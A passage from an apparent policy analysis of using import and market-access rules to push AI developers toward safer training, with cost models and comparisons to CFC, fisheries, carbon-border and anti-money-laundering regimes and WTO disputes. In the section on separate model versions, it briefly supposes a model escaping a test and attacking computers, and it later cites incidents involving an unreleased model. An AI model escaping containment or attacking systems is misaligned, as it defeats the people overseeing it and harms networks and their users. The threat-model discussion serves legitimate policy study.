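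They objected on practical grounds. In the same year, the United States banned the sale of certain nonessential products "containing or produced with CFCs", including imports (EPA, *Protection of Stratospheric Ozone*, 1993). A ban on a few named products is easier to enforce than one on everything a factory might have cleaned with a solvent.

AI use leaves even fewer traces than CFC use did, so the importer would have to trust declarations from suppliers, who may not know what their own contractors used. The Montreal panel could also expect its problem to shrink as factories gave up CFCs, whereas companies are using AI for more of their work.

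A ban on such products would also achieve little. A pump does not become dangerous because its designer used a model with poorly guarded weights. The ban would put more pressure on the developer, which would lose customers abroad, but it would be very expensive for companies that did nothing careless. An importer worried about AI-written software for power stations would do better to test the software.

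The drafter still has to distinguish selling a model from selling something made with it. A foreign website that passes each customer's text to an excluded model and returns the translation is offering that model under another name, so the rule should cover it, but not a translation agency whose staff consulted the model while preparing a document.

### Routes into the market

The estimates below assume that the importer has extended the example rule to business users and public purchasing. They are judgments, because no country has yet enforced such a rule.

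| Delivery route | Where the government can act | Cost of enforcement | Likely leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote use, bought from the developer | Developer, local representative, payment services | Low if the developer has local business to lose | Low to moderate, through VPNs and resellers |
| Phone app | App stores | Low | Moderate, through installed copies and the website |
| Another company's product or website | The company selling it, and its business customers | Moderate, because suppliers must disclose their models | Moderate, through hidden or switched models |
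| Cloud host | The host | Low for its catalogue, high for private machines | Moderate locally, high on foreign servers |
| Downloaded weights | Repositories and business users | High, because copies change name and form | Low among audited firms, high among individuals |
| Model inside a device | Customs, manufacturer, retailer | Low | Low, unless the device downloads the model later |
| Supply to public bodies | Agencies and contractors | Moderate, because agencies must check third-party tools | Low for direct purchases, higher inside other products |
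| Goods and services made with the model | Importers, through suppliers' declarations | Very high | Almost total, so the rule should leave them out |

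## How exporters respond and whether training becomes safer

Keeping a model off the market makes training safer only if developers change how they train so they can sell there. A developer facing the example rule can meet the three requirements everywhere, train a separate version for the importing country, leave that country, or ask its own government to oppose the rule.

### The developer's calculation

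A developer interested only in money would comply if

annual profit in the market × years of sales > cost of compliance + profit lost to delay.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a developer makes a profit of €5.2 billion a year worldwide, or €100 million a week, and expects the rule to last three years. Over those years, better security, supervision and audits cost it €200 million. Testing during training also delays one launch a year by a week in every market. If each delay costs a full week's profit, the three delays cost €300 million. That is probably too high, since customers would keep paying for the older model.

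| Importer | Share of worldwide profit | Profit there over three years | Compliance and delay | Gain from complying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One large importer | 20 per cent | €3,120 million | €500 million | €2,620 million |
| One small importer | 1 per cent | €156 million | €500 million | −€344 million |
| Ten small importers with one rule | 10 per cent | €1,560 million | €500 million | €1,060 million |

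The developer would comply for the large importer and abandon the small one. Four small importers, together worth €624 million, would be enough to make it comply, but only if they accepted the same evidence. If each required its own €160 million audits, every extra country would cost the developer more than the €156 million it earned there, and no coalition would be big enough.

A small importer could instead copy a large one's requirements. Once the developer has spent €500 million to stay in the large market, filing the same documents in a small country might cost it €2 million. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls a related pattern the "Brussels effect", in which companies follow EU standards worldwide because running two systems costs more. Copying would give the small importer a careful supplier but add little to the pressure on that supplier.

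Two companies' decisions fit this arithmetic. In March 2023 Italy's data-protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there. It restored the service about four weeks later, after adding privacy notices, an age check and a way to object to the use of personal data in training. Those changes were cheap and needed no new training run. In 2024 Meta withheld its open-weight Llama models that could interpret images from the EU, blaming unpredictable regulation. Meta gave the weights away, so it had little direct revenue to lose.

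A developer can comply with a rule while asking its government to fight it. In the example, staying out of the large market for one year would cost the developer €1.04 billion, about twice what it could save by defeating the rule, so it would do both. It would stay out of the small market whether or not anyone fought the rule on its behalf.

A dishonest developer could also improve its paperwork without changing its training. If convincing documents cost €20 million and inspectors can't tell that the training is unchanged, even the small market is worth keeping. A rule with weak checks might therefore produce more certificates but less safety than one with strict checks.

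### Why a separate version defeats the rule

If a carmaker fits cleaner exhausts only to the cars it sends to one country, the air in that country still improves. But a rule about training doesn't remove the danger that justified it if a developer trains one model carefully for the importing country and another carelessly for everyone else. Thieves could steal the careless model's weights and use them against the importing country's banks, or the model could escape from a test and attack computers there.

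For now, training a separate model for the large importer costs too much, at least for the largest models. Suppose a training run costs €400 million and the developer needs a new model each year. A separate version would require three extra runs, costing €1.2 billion, plus €200 million for compliance. The delays would affect only one fifth of the developer's profits, costing €60 million. The total of €1.46 billion is almost three times the cost of complying everywhere. If a run cost only €50 million, the total would be €410 million, and the separate version would be cheaper.

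Developers usually adapt one large model to different markets by adding filters or further training, so a condition on how that model was originally trained affects every version. But a developer could offer the importing country last year's model, or a much smaller one, and train its best model however it liked. Falling training costs will make this easier.

The drafter can close this route by making each sale depend on how the developer handles every model it trains above the threshold, as suggested earlier for models used inside a company. The developer would then have to pay the full €500 million or leave the market. A large importer could probably impose this condition, but a small one would be more likely to lose its supplier.

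### What fishing bans changed

Fishing crews killed about 130,000 dolphins in the eastern tropical Pacific in 1986 and fewer than 4,000 in 1993. Observers on board counted the dead animals, so the figures reflect what happened at sea. The American embargo was one of several causes. Large tuna canners announced in 1990 that they would stop buying tuna from boats that set nets on dolphins, the fishing nations agreed on limits for dolphin deaths in 1992, and crews became better at releasing dolphins from the nets. Nobody can say how much of the improvement would have happened without the embargo, but it gave foreign governments a reason to negotiate.

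The turtle law has a more mixed record. By the start of 1998 the United States had certified more than a dozen countries as having programmes comparable to its own, including Thailand, one of the four that sued. The device works where crews use it. Finkbeiner and colleagues estimated in 2011 that turtle deaths in American fisheries had fallen by about 94 per cent, from 71,000 a year to 4,600, after the United States introduced the device and other protections. But they warned that observers had covered little of the shrimp fleet, which accounted for most of the turtles caught.

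A certificate is weaker evidence, because a crew that fears losing shrimp can tie the escape opening shut after leaving port. Mexico lost its certification in 2010 and 2021, after American officials found that its programme no longer matched theirs, and regained it within months each time. Those withdrawals suggest that the inspections were more than a formality, and show that Mexico's compliance did not last without inspection.

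Exporters could also avoid the rule. The ban exempts farmed shrimp, and India became the largest supplier to the United States mainly by farming shrimp. In the early 2020s the United States still refused India's wild-caught shrimp. India thus sold more shrimp to the United States without changing how its trawlers fished, and the trawlers could sell their catch elsewhere.

Since 2010 the EU has used a system of warnings against illegal fishing. A country whose government fails to control its fleet receives a "yellow card". If it does not improve, it receives a "red card", which bars fish caught by its boats from the EU. By the end of 2024 the EU had warned more than 25 countries and territories and had banned fish from fewer than ten. About half of those warned satisfied the EU without facing a ban.

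The EU gave Thailand a yellow card, or warning, in April 2015. The Thai government rewrote its fishing law, required satellite tracking on larger boats and set up port inspections, and the EU withdrew the warning in January 2019. These changes were expensive, and officials could observe them. But in 2024 Thai legislators began work on amendments to loosen the law. Ghana cleared its first yellow card in 2015 and received another in 2021. A warning can therefore produce a quick response from a government that needs the market, but the importer has to keep checking after it lifts the warning.

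### Carbon pricing since CBAM

CBAM's deduction for carbon prices paid abroad gives foreign governments a reason to introduce carbon prices. Sustainable Global Supply Chains Report's *The EU's Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM)* (2025) describes this incentive as one purpose of the deduction. In 2021, when the Commission proposed CBAM, the World Bank counted 64 carbon-pricing schemes covering about 21 per cent of global greenhouse gas emissions. By 2025 there were about 80, covering about 28 per cent.

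CBAM did not cause all of that growth. Much of it came from China, which extended its national carbon market to steel, cement and aluminium in 2025. Chinese officials had planned to include those industries long before the EU charged anyone at the border, although CBAM may have influenced the timing. The evidence of CBAM's influence is stronger in Turkey, which sells a lot of steel and cement to the EU. Turkey passed a climate law in July 2025 that provides for a carbon market, and its officials had openly discussed CBAM as a reason to have one.

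A country can pass a carbon-pricing law without making pollution expensive. China gave companies in newly covered industries enough free allowances to match their verified emissions for 2024, their first year in its carbon market. Carbon markets often start this way, and the companies do have to measure their emissions, but a steelworks had almost no reason to burn less coal that year. The EU's practice of crediting only the carbon price a producer actually pays is a good defence against such laws.

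Companies can also redirect their exports. A steelmaker with one clean mill and one dirty mill can send the clean steel to Europe and sell the rest at home. The EU's imports become cleaner, but total emissions stay the same. This is similar to an AI developer training a separate version of a model for the regulated market, except that the steelmaker already owns both mills, while the developer has to pay for a second training run.

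The pressure is also greater on some countries than others. In 2021, iron and steel made up 30.8 per cent of Zambia's exports to the EU by value and 14.9 per cent of Zimbabwe's, according to the Sustainable Global Supply Chains Report. The report also cites an estimate that CBAM could affect 28,000 jobs in South Africa. Countries like these have strong reasons to respond, but they may lack the money and trained staff to measure emissions as the EU requires. A country where renewable energy is cheap could instead use the charge to attract new, cleaner factories.

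### What happened to checks on dirty money

Security and supervision both depend on what employees do in offices that outsiders rarely see. The closest comparison is the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), whose reviews were one model for the proposal to certify countries' oversight of AI.

FATF's public lists lead countries to change their laws. The political scientist Julia Morse found in 2019 that listed countries passed laws against financing terrorism faster than countries that had avoided listing. She argued that pressure from banks and investors helped to explain the difference. If a government ignores a listing, foreign banks may charge its companies more or refuse to deal with them.

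Practice has improved much less. In a 2022 review, FATF reported that 76 per cent of countries had satisfactorily adopted its technical standards, up from 36 per cent in 2012. Yet nearly all the countries it assessed still had low or moderate ratings for how well their banks and other firms prevented money laundering.

For *Global Shell Games* (2014), Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman tested whether firms that set up companies follow the international standards in practice. The standards require these firms to find out who will really own a company, because criminals use anonymous companies to hide money. The researchers posed as consultants who wanted to set up companies and sent more than 7,400 emails to about 3,700 firms in over 180 countries. Almost half of the replies did not ask for proper identification, and 22 per cent asked for none at all. Firms in tax havens, which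 had been under heavy pressure for years, did better than firms in rich countries such as the United States.

The comparison suggests that pressure can change daily practice as well as laws, but that the countries that write the standards may escape it. An AI importer that counted only written security policies would probably see the same rapid progress on paper. It would learn more from surprise tests, such as hiring people to attempt a break-in at a certified developer.

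None of these cases involved a product that customers could use over the internet, and the dolphin and turtle cases were easier to monitor because people could count the animals. The cases suggest that an importer with a valuable market can get foreign governments and companies to adopt rules within a few years. Whether their employees follow those rules depends on inspection, which the importer has to keep up.

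### Suing without a working appeal court

A government can challenge its developer's exclusion at the WTO. It must first hold consultations for up to 60 days, then ask for a panel. The WTO aims to finish the whole process in about a year, or about 15 months if there is an appeal, but many cases take longer. If the importing country loses, it can usually take up to another 15 months to change its law. Even if the WTO meets its target and nobody appeals, the developer might wait 27 months, and it would probably have replaced the model several times by then. The WTO does not normally award compensation for sales lost in the meantime.

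Since December 2019 the losing side has also been able to stop a ruling from taking effect. An appeal needs three Appellate Body judges, and the United States had blocked new appointments until only one remained. Under presidents of both parties, it complained that the judges had exceeded their authority. A country that loses before a panel can still file an appeal, but nobody can hear it, and the other members cannot adopt the panel's report while the appeal is pending. Lawyers call this appealing "into the void". By April 2025 members had appealed 32 panel reports this way.

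In March 2020 the EU and 15 other members agreed on a substitute, the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement. Participants promise to send appeals in disputes with one another to arbitrators, whose decision binds both sides. China joined early, and Japan, the United Kingdom and others have joined since, but the United States has stayed out. In July 2025 arbitrators ruled on the EU's complaint about Chinese court orders that stopped patent owners from suing abroad, and reversed important parts of a panel report that had favoured China.

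The route therefore depends on which two countries are in dispute. If the EU adopted the example rule and excluded a Chinese model, China could obtain a binding ruling through the arrangement. If the EU excluded an American model, the United States could win before a panel, but the EU could then block the report by appealing into the void. That would embarrass the EU, which has criticised others for doing the same and since 2021 has had a law that lets it retaliate when another country blocks a report this way. Still, Chinese developers have a more dependable legal route into the European market than American developers, whose government has relied more on threats.

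### American pressure on European rules

In February 2025 President Trump ordered officials to examine foreign rules that he said discriminated against American technology companies. He named the EU's Digital Markets Act, which restricts how the largest platforms favour their own services, and its Digital Services Act, which covers harmful and illegal content online. Two months later the European Commission fined Apple €500 million and Meta €200 million under the Digital Markets Act. By April 2026, EU fines on large technology companies had totalled more than $7 billion over two years, according to a CNBC report cited in The Next Web's *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules*.

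The Office of the US Trade Representative has threatened to retaliate against European companies over digital taxes, according to Accounting Today's *US threatens to retaliate against EU firms over digital tax*. In a post, the office warned that American law permits "fees or restrictions on foreign services" and named European companies that had benefited from access to the American market, including SAP, DHL and Mistral AI. Mistral develops large language models, so a European government that excluded an American model could see its own best-known AI company shut out in return.

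The main American tool is Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which allows duties and other sanctions against countries whose practices the government finds unjustifiable, unreasonable or discriminatory. *The Case for Using Section 301 to Retaliate Against Discriminatory EU Policies* (2026), an advocacy paper from the Washington think tank ITIF, sets out how the government could use it against the Digital Markets Act if talks failed. Events soon moved in the direction the paper proposed.

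On 23 July 2026, the day the Commission fined Google €890 million, US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer called two recent Commission actions on Google's Android and search services "de facto forced technology transfer" (USTR's *Ambassador Greer Issues Statement on the European Union Creating Uncertainty* (2026)). An importer that asked American developers for access logs or saved copies of their models should expect the same accusation, which is another reason to leave sensitive evidence at the developer's office.

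The next day, Trump announced an investigation and predicted "a substantial TARIFF" on the EU (Superville and Binkley, 2026, *Trump says the US will investigate EU trade practices*). The announcement did not start the legal process. TrendForce's *Google fined €890 million by the EU* (2026) explains that USTR would normally have to publish a notice and take comments first, and that no formal opening was visible by 27 July. It also points out that the duties could fall on goods unrelated to the dispute. Makers of wine or machinery, for example, might face duties because of a rule about software.

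Argus Media's *US levels new tariff threat against EU* (2026) reports that the EU already faced a new 10 per cent American tariff. That tariff also came from a Section 301 investigation, this one into production methods. The day before Trump's announcement, the White House had imposed duties on more than 60 countries, accusing them of failing to enforce bans on goods made with forced labour. The duties replaced temporary ones that Trump had introduced after the Supreme Court struck down his largest tariffs. JETRO (2026), Japan's trade promotion agency, says they were meant to restore the administration's "reciprocal" tariff policy. If so, the government used forced labour as the legal basis for tariffs it wanted anyway. Exporters fear that any production-method rule could be used the same way.

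The following month Andrew Puzder, the American ambassador to the EU, called CBAM protectionist. S&P Global's *Brussels defends CBAM after US ambassador's protectionism claim* (2026) quotes the Commission's reply that it treats all countries equally on the basis of verified emissions. A day later the US government threatened action unless the EU reined in its environmental and human rights rules, which it said burdened American companies unfairly (Wälde, *US threatens EU over its green reporting rules*, 2026). Meanwhile, a US Energy Department laboratory was gathering views for a study of CBAM's effects on American exporters, and the Center for Climate and Energy Solutions (C2ES, 2026) contributed.

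In October the United States opened a probe of CBAM, calling it a discriminatory trade rule, according to Euronews' *US probes EU carbon border tax over potential trade barriers* (2026). USTR is considering whether the charge and its planned expansion harm American producers (Law360's *USTR Probes EU Carbon Tax's Impact On US Trade*). The probe is separate from Russia's WTO case, and the United States can decide whether CBAM is unfair without waiting for a WTO panel.

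About two months after the probe began, EU lawmakers provisionally agreed to extend CBAM to 417 more products made largely of steel or aluminium from January 2028 (Silva 2026, *EU widens CBAM to 417 downstream goods, retains safeguard clause*). The EU has so far maintained this production-method rule under American pressure, but it has not yet had to choose between keeping CBAM and avoiding new duties imposed because of it.

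A smaller importer would find it harder to resist. Suppose the small country in the earlier calculation sells €20 billion of goods a year to the developer's home country. If sales held up, a 10 per cent duty would cost its exporters and their customers €2 billion a year between them. The developer's profit in the small country is only €52 million a year, so the developer's home government could threaten damage almost 40 times as large. The small country's finance minister might drop the rule before lawyers had reviewed it. Importers acting together would be harder to single out, which may matter more to them than the extra pressure on the developer.

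### Models that nobody offers for sale

The example rule gives an importing country no leverage over a developer that sells nothing there. A company may earn more by keeping its best model for its own research than by selling access to it. Extending the rule to every large model a developer trains would cover a model kept for research, but only if the developer sold another product in that country. Even the extended rule would have given an importer no leverage over Safe Superintelligence, an American company founded in 2024, which announced that it would release no product until it had built an AI far more capable than people.

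A strict rule could make developers slightly more secretive. If selling a model brings inspections and using it privately does not, a developer with a valuable private use has another reason to delay release. For most companies, sales revenue will matter more because they have to pay for their chips. But the incidents of July 2026 included an unreleased model, so a rule that covers only models for sale can miss harmful ones.

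Governments may also train models for their armies or intelligence services. A ministry that wants a model to break into foreign networks does not need permission to offer it to the public in those countries, and it would not share its security plans with their regulators. Only an agreement between governments could limit such a project, and it would be far harder to check a ministry's compliance than that of a company that wants customers.

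Other developers sell models but don't need the importing country's market. A Chinese company with hundreds of millions of users at home may lose little by giving up a small foreign market, and a developer that publishes its weights for free has even less to lose.

Partial coverage can still be worth having. Suppose ten developers each have a 2 per cent chance a year of losing the weights of a dangerous model to thieves, and these risks are independent. The chance of at least one theft in a year is

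1 − 0.98^10 ≈ 18 per cent.

If a sales rule makes six of them halve their risk and the other four ignore it, the chance falls to

1 − (0.99^6 × 0.98^4) ≈ 13 per cent.

The figures are invented, and the result would be worse if the four that ignored the rule were also the most careless. But if an importer did nothing because it could not reach everyone, the chance would stay at 18 per cent.

It would also struggle to find a better way to influence the other six. Most countries cannot license training that happens abroad, and only a few make chips or chipmaking machines that they could refuse to sell. They can ask developers' home governments to regulate, but those governments can easily decline if refusing has no consequences. They can also spend money on protecting their own hospitals and banks, which helps against a stolen model regardless of who trained it but gives developers no reason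 to train the next one more carefully. Restricting market access is an option for more countries, because nearly every country has customers that some developer would like to keep.
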